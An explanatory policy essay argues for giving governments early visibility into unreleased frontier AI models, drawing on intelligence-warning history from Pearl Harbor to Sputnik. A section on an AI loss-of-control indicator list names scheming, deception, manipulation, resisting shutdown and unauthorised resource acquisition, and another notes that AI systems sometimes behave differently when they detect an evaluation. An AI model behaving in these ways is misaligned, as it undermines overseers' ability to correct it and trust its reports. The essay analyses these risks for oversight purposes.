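# The national security case for telling governments about unreleased frontier AI capabilities

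## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. A handful of private companies build most of these models, and their staff can use a new one for weeks or months before anyone outside the company knows what it can do. Some security analysts consider this delay dangerous. They argue that officials cannot plan military, cyber or biological defence around capabilities they don't know about, so governments should learn about the strongest models before the public can use them. US policy already reflects this idea. Executive Order 14409 defines a class of "covered frontier models" whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified test.

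### From training to release

Training starts with a long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks alone. Engineers test intermediate versions, so a company often has hints of a new ability before the model is finished. The company's own staff and systems then begin to use the model, a stage called internal deployment. The company may release it later, after safety tests, work on safeguards and decisions about price.

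AI companies do more with unreleased models than test them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the jobs companies give these models: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. They note that Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as widely used internally during the later stages of its development.

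Companies' best internal models are therefore ahead of the public ones by at least the time between first internal use and release, and companies have reasons to lengthen that gap. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. A model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals lack it. Release also allows distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the stronger model's outputs. One participant expected companies to hold back their largest models and sell their own distilled versions. Participants also said that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting work against secrecy. The expectations of 20 people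 are weak evidence of what companies will do, but the incentives they describe do exist.

Once a model is on sale, outsiders start to learn about it without any official effort. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as the channels. A model that only employees can use prompts none of these.

### What a government might learn

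"Visibility" covers several arrangements that would let a government do quite different things. In the most basic, developers only tell the government that a model exists. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report plans to train certain powerful models, along with who held the weights and how the company protected them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

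Sharing test results goes further, and the same order required companies to do this for red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the order did not require companies to run any safety tests, and that a company had no duty to tell anyone if an engineer noticed a worrying ability during development, outside a formal test.

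Hands-on access lets government experts run their own tests, including tests that draw on classified knowledge. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give this access to the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Testers learn more about what a thief could do with a model if they can test it without its safeguards.

The other arrangements can miss a model that keeps changing or that the company never releases. Regular reports on internal use cover both cases. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. One of their four priority questions is how the capabilities of internal models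 differ from those of public ones, for example through a jump in cyber-offence. They concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. Giving outsiders access to the models could provide that check. Companies can evidently arrange this, since in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine their most capable internal models.

None of this gives a government the power to approve or forbid a model, though some proponents of visibility also propose powers of that kind. Egan, Michaels and Withers mostly ask for better information in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But they also want officials to prepare a mandatory testing regime that would stop developers from deploying dual-use systems until they had demonstrated adequate safeguards, which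 amounts to a licence. Wasil and colleagues imagine the government halting a dangerous project within 48 hours of detecting it. A reader can accept the case for visibility without accepting either idea.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capabilities that could decide a military, cyber or biological contest may appear first inside private companies.
2. Hostile actors can get hold of those capabilities, or match them.
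3. Defences take time to put in place.
4. Governments hold defences, or knowledge needed for defence, that companies do not.
5. Governments that learned early would use what they learned.

Therefore governments need visibility into frontier models before release.

The argument depends on each of its premises. If hostile actors could never reach the capability, a government might still want it for its own forces, but it would have nothing to defend against. If defences could be put in place instantly, an announcement on release day would be soon enough. If companies held all the relevant defences, they could warn software makers and laboratories directly, without involving the government. And early knowledge protects nobody unless the government acts on it.

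The premises also support a slightly stronger conclusion. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argue that the theft of internal models is a greater danger to American interests than anything on public sale, and that companies cannot secure these models alone. If so, the useful time to notify the government is when a capability appears inside the company, which may be long before release, because the model can be stolen from then on.

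### The lead-time test

The premises about hostile access and slow defences combine into a simple test. Let $t_N$ be the date on which a government learns of a capability, $t_H$ the date on which hostile actors can use it, and $R$ the response time, meaning how long a given defence takes to put in place. The capability takes the government by surprise when

$$t_H - t_N < R.$$

The left-hand side is the lead time. Hostile actors may get the capability through its release, theft or independent replication, so $t_H$ is the date of whichever happens first.

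Suppose a company tells the government about a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 June. The lead time is 92 days, which is enough for a software-patching campaign that takes 60 days but not for a vaccine programme that takes a year. If thieves copy the weights on 1 April, the lead time shrinks to 31 days, which is too short for the patching as well. The type of release also matters, because a company can monitor and cut off customers of a hosted model, but anyone who downloads published weights can strip out the safeguards.

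Nobody knows $t_H$ in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, handles this by treating it as random. In this model a sophisticated adversary has several routes to an adequate substitute, each with a constant chance of success per unit of time, and the chances add up to a total rate $\lambda_S$. Selected defenders receive the new model at once, deploy protection at rate $\mu$, and gain an exclusive head start only if they finish before both the adversary's success and the public release at time $\tau$. Under those assumptions the probability of a head start is

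$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

Commey's baseline value for $\lambda_S$ is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years before the adversary gets the capability. With a three-month window before release, a defence that needs three months on average has a 57 percent chance of being ready in time, and one that needs a year has a 20 percent chance. Postponing release for ever would raise the slower defence's chance only to 51 percent, because theft and replication would continue. If the company tells nobody for six months, the adversary has a 38 percent chance of getting the capability before the government hears about it. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The rate is an assumption, and keeping it constant probably overstates the adversary's chances in the first weeks, when no rival could have trained an equivalent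 from scratch.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to estimate how much a head start might help the defender, with capabilities measured on five real models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Giving the newest model to the defender alone, and leaving the attacker one generation behind, lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26, or by about a quarter. That result is for a defender who has the model, and one who had only been told about it would gain less.

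Commey's model also gives a reason to doubt that telling governments is enough. Secrecy delays those who have no other way to get the capability, so it may delay a volunteer who maintains widely used software more than a foreign intelligence service. If officials keep what they learn to themselves, most of the people who would have to repair vulnerable systems are no better off.

### The proponents

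The most dramatic version comes from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. In March 2025, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its forthcoming model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Their leading worry is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could strike first and disable any cyber retaliation. The other four problems are shifts in the balance of power, non-experts gaining the means to build dangerous weapons, AI systems acting outside human control, and instability as states race one another.

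Mitre argues only that it is plausible for decisive capabilities to appear first in private laboratories, and his example of the million programmers is a thought experiment. He also gives a reason to doubt how decisive it would be to have a capability first, since military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. On hostile access he only mentions proliferation risks, and he assumes without argument that defences are slow. He wants national security officials to understand the current technology, experiment with it on adequate computers and networks, and plan for contingencies such as a Chinese lead. These requests are modest and do not include a duty to notify the government. In his scenario the company has already announced its model, and the problem is that Washington has no response ready.

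*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, bases its case on the duties of the state. It proposes making the US government formally responsible for judging what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, including strategic surprise. Officials would therefore need "ongoing knowledge of, and access to, the most advanced models", partly to decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure them. The evaluators would work inside and outside the companies, protect their trade secrets and stay at arm's length from regulators. One of the paper's four authors, Jason Matheny, was then head of RAND, so it is not a wholly independent second opinion.

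Zelikow and colleagues are most convincing on the premise that governments have something companies lack. Companies do not hold classified threat intelligence, and they have little commercial reason to study how an enemy might train a model to do terrible harm. Egan and colleagues add that Anthropic has relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to help assess the nuclear risks of its models. This is good evidence that governments are needed to recognise some dangers, but weaker evidence that they hold the remedies, which in software belong largely to private vendors and maintainers. Zelikow and colleagues also argue that adversaries can get access to advanced models, noting that the Chinese military was using Meta's openly released Llama 3 and that restrictions can slow proliferation without preventing it. They largely assume that defences take time. They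 want work on evaluation and countermeasures to start immediately but do not estimate how long a response would take. Their comparison with vaccine research, where scientists must handle dangerous pathogens, supports hands-on access to advanced models. Some of the surprises they fear would come from foreign models built quite differently, which visibility into American companies would not directly reveal.

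The proposal from Wasil and colleagues is the most practical of the three. Officials would regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, about the most impressive and most worrying capabilities and how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Nuclear and aviation inspectors already conduct similar interviews. Wasil and colleagues also recommend resident auditors, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and a dedicated preparedness unit. Interviews could reveal half-formed suspicions that never show up in test results, provided that employees feel free to talk.

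Wasil and colleagues build their case on scenarios, including one in which a foreign state steals a model's weights with an insider's help and another in which users defeat the safeguards on published weights to make biological weapons. The scenarios illustrate how hostile access could happen and why employees would notice first, but they cannot show how likely these events are. Wasil and colleagues list their assumptions about rapid progress and poor control at the outset and claim only that these are plausible. Their loss-of-control scenario falls outside the five premises because it does not require a hostile actor.

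Egan and colleagues come nearest to stating the whole argument, and they give the fullest treatment of slow defences. They point out that many of the most important responses to AI-enabled threats lie outside AI, in hardening infrastructure or expanding biodefence, and that these take time to scale up. Testing American models early shows what others will soon have, because frontier capabilities reliably appear in foreign, cheaper or openly released models shortly afterwards.

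The remaining premise is that governments would act on what they learned, and all these authors think the ability to do so still has to be built. Zelikow and colleagues wrote that governments lacked the technical teams and infrastructure for the work. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, or whose superior fails to see why it matters. Egan and colleagues write that a typical federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to implementation, while the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days the Trump administration took to produce its 2025 AI Action Plan.

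The Chinese company DeepSeek's launch of its R1 model in January 2025 suggests that the worry is well founded. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, the launch shocked American policymakers but hardly surprised AI researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the lack of frequent contact between officials and researchers, which supports Wasil's interviews. But the information that Washington missed was already public, in publications and patents that had shown the progress as it happened.

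## What does the study of intelligence warning say about avoiding surprise?

Washington's failure to notice DeepSeek's published progress resembles its failure to anticipate Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The US government had already gathered a good deal of evidence that an attack was coming, and historians and intelligence officers have argued ever since about why the evidence did not help. Their work bears most directly on the last of the five premises, that governments would use what they learned about unreleased models.

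### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), explained the surprise with two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the surrounding information that points elsewhere or is irrelevant. In 1941 plenty of evidence suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia. The evidence that pointed to Hawaii was spread across several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of it, secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used it, and nobody at the centre combined it.

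*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how much warning the United States had before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 an admiral in Hawaii told his superiors that Japan would probably strike first with an air attack on Pearl Harbor, and war games at the Naval War College opened with that attack. On 27 November 1941 the Navy sent a war warning. It also knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country expects to abandon its embassies within days, but it did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii. About an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a group of approaching aircraft. The duty officer thought they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

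These facts stand out now because the attack happened. At the time, the two commanders in Hawaii were waiting for clearer signs. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials prepared for familiar dangers rather than likely ones. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he added that people seldom act decisively while they still doubt that a crisis is real, and that by the time they are certain, they have usually missed their chance.

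A company's notice about a dangerous AI model would contain trade secrets and perhaps classified test results. Officials would have much the same reasons to restrict it to a few people as the Navy had for its secrecy rules in 1941, and they might again leave out the people who could have used it.

### Strategic and tactical warning

*Strategic Warning* (Davis 2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes between tactical and strategic warning. Tactical warning covers who will carry out a particular attack, and when, where and how. Strategic warning covers changes in the level or character of a danger, and comes well before anyone sees signs of a specific incident, so that officials can reconsider their defences and contingency plans. Davis thought that good intelligence could make tactical surprise rarer but never eliminate it, because attackers also learn from experience.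 He therefore wanted agencies to stop treating the avoidance of surprise as the goal and to judge their warnings by the damage they prevented.

Davis gives the analogy of a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit good locks, lights and an alarm. He also cites an argument by intelligence scholars that a well-prepared government with no warning of an attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared government that is warned.

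Early notice of an AI capability would almost always be strategic warning. If a test showed that a new model could break into hospital networks, officials would learn that such attacks were about to become easier, but not which hospital to protect or from whom. The notice would therefore be useful only for the slow, general preparation that Davis had in mind.

Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as a warning analyst in the US government, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that analysts should assess an enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities. An old military rule limits them to capabilities, because intentions are invisible and can change overnight. But states never do many of the hostile things they could do, so an analyst who reported capabilities alone would be warning constantly. Grabo considered an unusual military build-up among the best evidence of intention, because states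 rarely pay for large preparations without a purpose.

Judging an adversary's intentions directly is risky. In September 1962, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. According to Davis, the analysts did not know how badly informed Nikita Khrushchev was about the seriousness of American warnings against doing so.

### How an indications-and-warning list works

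Intelligence agencies try to make these judgements more systematic with a method called indications and warning. Copple's account of Israel's experience before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973 illustrates each step and how the whole method can fail.

Analysts start with a scenario, an account of how the feared event would unfold. Israeli intelligence expected that any Egyptian attack would begin with a bombing campaign against Israel's air power, as Egypt's Soviet-based doctrine prescribed. Analysts then derive indicators from the scenario, which are observable steps the adversary would have to take. The Israelis had an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", according to which Egypt would not fight until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent an Israeli counterattack deep inside Egypt.

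Analysts next need a source of information for each indicator. Israel used imagery and human agents to watch Egyptian airfields. An indicator is a possible sign, and it becomes an indication when a source reports that the step is actually happening. Analysts then need a threshold for how many indications, and how serious, justify an alert. Israel assumed that Egypt's preparations would give it 48 hours of unmistakable notice. Once the evidence crosses the threshold, analysts alert the people with the authority to act, who decide how to respond. In Israel's case, they had to decide whether to call up the reserves, which the country planned to do at least two days before a war.

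Egypt had concluded that its air force would take unacceptable losses in a bombing campaign, so it planned to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces first. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, and Israeli analysts had grown used to seeing troops there. Shortly before the attack, Egypt also announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. On 5 October, Israel's senior commanders realised what was happening, and they ordered a partial call-up the next morning, the day of the attack. The Israelis had seen a great deal, but it did not count towards the threshold because their scenario was wrong.

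A written list of warning signs has a clear advantage over case-by-case judgement, because analysts and officials who agree on a threshold in advance will find it harder to explain away each piece of evidence as it arrives. But they may overlook whatever is not on the list.

### A list for losing control of AI

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the same method to AI. Its scenario is one in which a system departs from its authorised limits and the human operator can no longer stop it or reverse the result. The think tank proposes seven indicators:

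- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators
- deception, by false statements or by omission
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as permissions or outside help
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but causes harm in new situations
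- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour while the system is in use

A scale runs from level 0, at which nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to level 5, at which control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different products or uses. Level 4 requires widespread incidents, at least three indicators appearing together in a single case, and evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

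The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, academic research and products, which by its own definitions puts the world at level 2 or above. It also concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, so the indicators may be present even if loss of control is not close. Analysts can draw on decades of observed wars to judge which indicators matter in an ordinary military list, but they have to guess how much weight to give each of these.

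The scale is also weak for unreleased models, because Levels 2 to 4 depend largely on incidents in production. Misbehaviour during internal deployment would raise the level only if the company reported it. The scale lacks the method's final step as well, since the institute attaches no decision to any level and leaves specific countermeasures to later publications.

Analysts could write a similar list for the AI capabilities that hostile actors might use. One invented scenario is a model that finds software flaws faster than vendors can repair them. The indicators might be that the model breaks into a simulated company network without help and that it finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The threshold could be both results in the same month, and the decision could be to convene the affected vendors within a week. Only the company or a tester with access could observe either indicator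 before release, so governments would need visibility into unreleased models to use this method.

### Counting false alarms

Any threshold will produce some false alarms, and when the feared event is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

Suppose a government receives 40 notices a year about new models or major improvements, and two of them involve a decisive capability. Its test detects 90 percent of decisive capabilities and wrongly raises an alarm for 20 percent of the others. In an average year, the test would produce 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms and 38 × 0.2 = 7.6 false ones. Even with that high detection rate, only 1.8 of 9.4 alarms, or about one in five, would be correct.

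In general, if $p$ is the share of notices that involve a decisive capability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

The table keeps the 40 notices and two decisive capabilities and changes only the accuracy of the test.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right | Decisive capabilities missed a year |
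|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 1.8 | 7.6 | 19% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 20% | 2.0 | 7.6 | 21% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 34% | 1.0 |

Perfect detection barely improves the share of alarms that are right, because the false alarms come from the 38 harmless notices. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20 to 5 percent makes about half the alarms right. But testers often cut false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, which makes them miss more real dangers, as in the last row. The share also depends on how many capabilities are decisive. If eight of the 40 notices were decisive, 53 percent of the original test's alarms would be right.

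A second test of the same quality, applied only to the 9.4 alarms, would raise the share that are correct from 19 to 52 percent, but it would also nearly double the number of missed capabilities, from 0.2 to 0.38 a year. These figures hold only if the two tests make independent errors. If both give false alarms for the same reason, the second adds little.

An alarm that is right one time in five still justifies, on average, any response that costs less than about a fifth of the damage it would prevent if the alarm were right. Asking a few engineers to check a vulnerable program easily passes that test, while disconnecting part of the power grid might not. So it makes sense to require less evidence for cheap responses than for expensive ones.

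*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study that revisits Pearl Harbor, models the analyst's basic choice as whether to alert a decision-maker now or wait to learn more while the situation changes. Each extra week of testing an unreleased model may improve the verdict, but it also uses up a week of lead time.

False alarms also damage trust in later warnings. Davis lists memories of past false warnings among the reasons officials reject sound ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) gives a recent example. American agencies warned their allies before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

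Some apparent false alarms are successes, because the warning gave officials time to prevent the harm. If, before a model's release, vendors repaired every flaw it could exploit, no attack would follow, and sceptics could say the government had worried about nothing. A government that tracks how accurate its AI warnings are would need to record what it did after each one as well as what happened.

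### From hostile states to domestic companies

Most of this doctrine grew out of attacks by foreign enemies, rather than inventions such as Sputnik. The enemies hid their preparations and sometimes staged false ones. A government can learn about an AI company in its own country much more easily. It can ask what the company's newest model does, visit its offices, or pass a law that requires an answer, none of which Israel could do with Egypt.

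But a company may not know the answer. Its engineers can miss abilities that nobody thought to test, and the Institute for Security and Technology cites evidence that AI systems sometimes change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. An honest company could therefore still give false reassurance.

A company might also be dishonest about what its model can do. It might overstate the model's power to impress investors, or to persuade lawmakers that only a few trusted firms should build such systems. It might understate that power to avoid a delay or a new rule. These incentives do not prove that any company has misled officials, but they make an analyst's job unusually difficult. A state preparing a surprise attack generally wants to look less threatening than it is, so the analyst knows the likely direction of the error, whereas a company's claims could be wrong in either direction.

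Grabo's reasoning about capabilities and intentions also applies poorly to AI models. When a foreign army stockpiles bridging equipment beside a river, the stockpile is evidence of both, whereas a company's new model is evidence only of a capability. The people who might misuse the model are elsewhere, and the company's notice would not cover their plans or how soon they could steal or copy it. Knowing about the capability therefore gives a warning analyst roughly half of what they need. Officials would have to combine the notice with ordinary foreign intelligence to have a strategic warning in the full sense, which is a reason to send notices to people who can do that.

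Frequent reports could have the same effect as the Egyptian exercises, even if no one intends to deceive. If companies report new models every week or two, each somewhat better than the last, officials will become used to the notices and could mistake a decisive improvement for a routine update. Numerical thresholds help officials notice improvements of an expected kind. For unexpected kinds, the regular interviews with researchers that Wasil and colleagues proposed seem more promising than a list.

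### Disbelief and delay

The hardest objection to early notice is that governments often have the information and do nothing. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He attributed the major intelligence failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and only secondarily to analysts who missed relevant data. He therefore considered intelligence failures inseparable from policy failures and thought no reform would eliminate them.

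Betts was also sceptical of the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, appointing a devil's advocate and merging agencies. Leaders have little time for some of them, and others create new problems. In the invented example above, an official who applied worst-case analysis to every notice would raise 40 alarms a year, 38 of them false.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 support Betts. Davis found in the public record that intelligence agencies had warned of a high and rising likelihood of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that many responsible officials received the warning and believed it but did not take protective measures to match. One explanation Davis reports is that acting on the warning would have meant spending money, inconveniencing the public and offending special interests and parts of the bureaucracy.

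Scholars call this the warning–response gap. Ikani shows where in the process it arises. She grades warnings on three criteria: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached people who could act, and whether those people took it seriously. On the second, she quotes Grabo's remark that warning "that exists only in the mind of the analyst is useless".

Her five grades run from full success to complete failure. In a full success, decision-makers receive an accurate warning in time, accept it, understand it and know that they are responsible for considering a response. A near success has small inaccuracies or delays that do not prevent effective action. In the middle grade, officials still act, but incomplete analysis or poor communication narrows their options. A significant failure is a vague or late warning that leads to limited action. In a complete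 failure, no warning arrives, or the people who receive it cannot understand it or agree on what to do. One warning can receive different grades in different respects. The American warning about Ukraine was a full success in Washington, where the Biden administration accepted it, even though it did not stop the invasion.

On this scale, a duty to notify the government about unreleased models would mostly improve the first two grades. A company could get an accurate report to the right official in an afternoon, but the third grade would still depend on that official.

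Supporters of early notice can reply that it moves the decision earlier, and that an earlier decision helps even a slow government. The lead-time test makes the disagreement precise. Let $D$ be the time officials take to believe a warning and agree on a response. The capability then takes them by surprise when

$$t_H-t_N<D+R.$$

In the earlier example of a release on 1 June, notice on 1 March would leave 32 days to deliberate before the 60-day patching campaign had to start. If the company waited until 1 May to give notice, even an immediate decision would come too late.

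The critics' best answer is that $D$ is not fixed. Officials who refuse to believe in a danger until they see it will start patching on release day, whether the notice came in March or in May, and finish around the end of July. More notice would hardly have helped Israel, whose intelligence services had a report of Hamas's attack plan 14 months before 7 October 2023. Copple recounts that officials dismissed the report as "aspirational".

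Copple recommends against making plans that depend on unambiguous warning. She describes a meeting of US military planners who argued for more than 90 minutes about what such a warning would look like and disagreed more at the end than at the start. For AI, this would mean deciding beforehand which test results would trigger which preparations, so that work can begin before anyone is certain. Davis would also involve the officials responsible for defences in every stage of the analysis, starting with the choice of topic, reasoning that people are more willing to act on conclusions they helped to reach.

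Unreleased models are easier to demonstrate in advance than most threats in this literature. A sceptical official can watch a model break into a test network, but nobody could have shown a sceptic the Egyptian crossing of the Suez Canal before it happened in 1973. A demonstration should convince sceptics sooner, but it would do much less to make officials accept the drawbacks of acting. Those drawbacks were the obstacle in 2001, when many of the officials who failed to act already believed the warning.

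## What did Sputnik and the founding of ARPA teach about technological surprise?

US officials also believed a warning and did little about it before Sputnik, the most famous technological surprise of the Cold War. Declassified documents show that President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers had known for years that a Soviet satellite was probably coming. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and the launch shocked the American public. Four months later the US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, which describes itself as the nation's commitment never again to face a strategic technical surprise.

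### What officials knew before the launch

In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel of scientists to study how technology could protect the country from surprise attack. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the panel, and more than 40 scientists took part. They wanted more "hard facts" behind intelligence estimates and recommended starting work immediately on a very small satellite. According to its minutes for 17 March 1955, the National Security Council heard the panel's findings and assigned each recommendation to a department, which had about two months to reply.

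The replies were perceptive. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*, sent that June, predicted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige". It added that if the Soviet Union launched first, Soviet propaganda would present the satellite as proof that communism produced better science and industry.

The Council's planners had reached a similar view in a policy paper of May 1955, NSC 5520, which survives with the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957). They thought the United States could orbit a satellite weighing 5 to 10 pounds in 1957 or 1958, for about $20 million. They also thought a Soviet success might frighten people in other countries and weaken their will to resist communist threats, because a rocket that can put an object into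 orbit is closely related to an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's special assistants, attached a letter calling the effort to launch a satellite a race that the country must not lose. Eisenhower approved the programme.

Intelligence analysts then tried to work out when the Soviet satellite would launch. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reconstructs what the analysts told other officials.

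| Date | Assessment or report |
|---|---|
| September 1954 | Launching a small satellite within three years is almost certainly feasible, and the two countries are about equally capable |
| December 1955 | The Soviet Union could have a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | It could launch in late 1956 or early 1957 if it spared no cost or effort |
| October 1956 | It will make a major effort to be first, and could launch in early 1957 |
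| March 1957 | It could launch in 1957 |
| April 1957 | It seems to be preparing a launch, of either a missile or a satellite |
| 5 July 1957 | The evidence is too thin to give a probability for any date |
| 17 July 1957 | A Soviet scientist has said that the launch will be in September or October |
| 30 September 1957 | A Soviet scientist says that the satellite is still undergoing tests |

The analysts gave good strategic warning, since they got the year right. Their tactical warning was poor, because a few days before the launch they were still circulating a report that made it seem some way off. A CIA web page claims that the agency's scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, but the article from that month was more cautious, noting that recent official Soviet announcements "revealed nothing new".

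Some of the uncertainty may have been avoidable. Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, recalled that by May 1957 her colleagues knew the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. She said a colonel on the analytical side refused to circulate the information because it came from the Soviets. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that predicted a launch in those months, so Page may have misremembered the date. They were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had an interest in showing that it had not failed. But their main claim, that the White House expected a satellite, agrees with records from other parts of the government.

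Officials knew much less about how good Soviet rockets were. When Moscow announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it. Sputnik then turned out to weigh about 180 pounds, at least 18 times as much as the satellite described in NSC 5520. According to the minutes of the National Security Council meeting on 10 October 1957, CIA director Allen Dulles said that the launch had not come as a surprise, but Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that Soviet long-range rocketry was even more advanced than the Americans had thought.

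One of the CIA's own reviews found that the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Another noted that analysts had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

### Why the warning changed so little

Eisenhower had reasons not to treat the satellite as a race. He wanted to keep military rocket technology secret and avoid delaying the missile programme. He also wanted to establish a right to fly satellites over other countries, so that the United States could later use them for reconnaissance. A peaceful scientific satellite seemed the best way to establish that right. In 1955 his administration therefore chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which had better scientific instruments but relied on a partly undeveloped rocket. Vanguard could not be ready before 1958, about a year later than the Army's proposal to use its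 existing Redstone rocket.

The administration had another chance to reconsider five months before Sputnik. According to the National Security Council's minutes for 10 May 1957, the estimated cost of the American programme had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million. Eisenhower complained that scientists were filling the satellite with expensive instruments before anyone had shown they could put one into orbit. The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, said that the programme had "too many promoters and no bankers". Dulles warned that the Soviets could use it for propaganda if the United States gave up. Eisenhower agreed to continue the programme without making it more elaborate, and he did not order anyone to speed it up.

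The government had enough notice by the lead-time test. The December 1955 estimate came more than 21 months before Sputnik, and the Army might have launched a satellite in that time. It put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958, only 119 days after Sputnik. As in 2001, officials believed the warning but had other priorities.

Some of those priorities were sensible. At the October meeting Quarles observed that Sputnik had flown over practically every country on earth without protest, which helped establish the right of passage that Eisenhower wanted. The satellite, which transmitted beeps, was not a military threat. But Eisenhower misjudged the politics, even though the CIA, Rockefeller and his own Council had all told him how the public would react.

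Secrecy made that reaction worse. The CIA had told a few senior members of Congress about the Soviet satellite, but most members knew nothing about it. One congressman accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Eisenhower was calm partly because of photographs taken over the Soviet Union by the U-2, a secret spy plane, but he could not mention them without revealing the flights. In November Dulles advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused, and his assurances convinced few people.

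### ARPA and the idea of learning by paying

Van Atta writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that Sputnik does not look like a particularly significant technical achievement in retrospect, but that its psychological and political effects were massive. One of those effects was ARPA, which Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy established on 7 February 1958.

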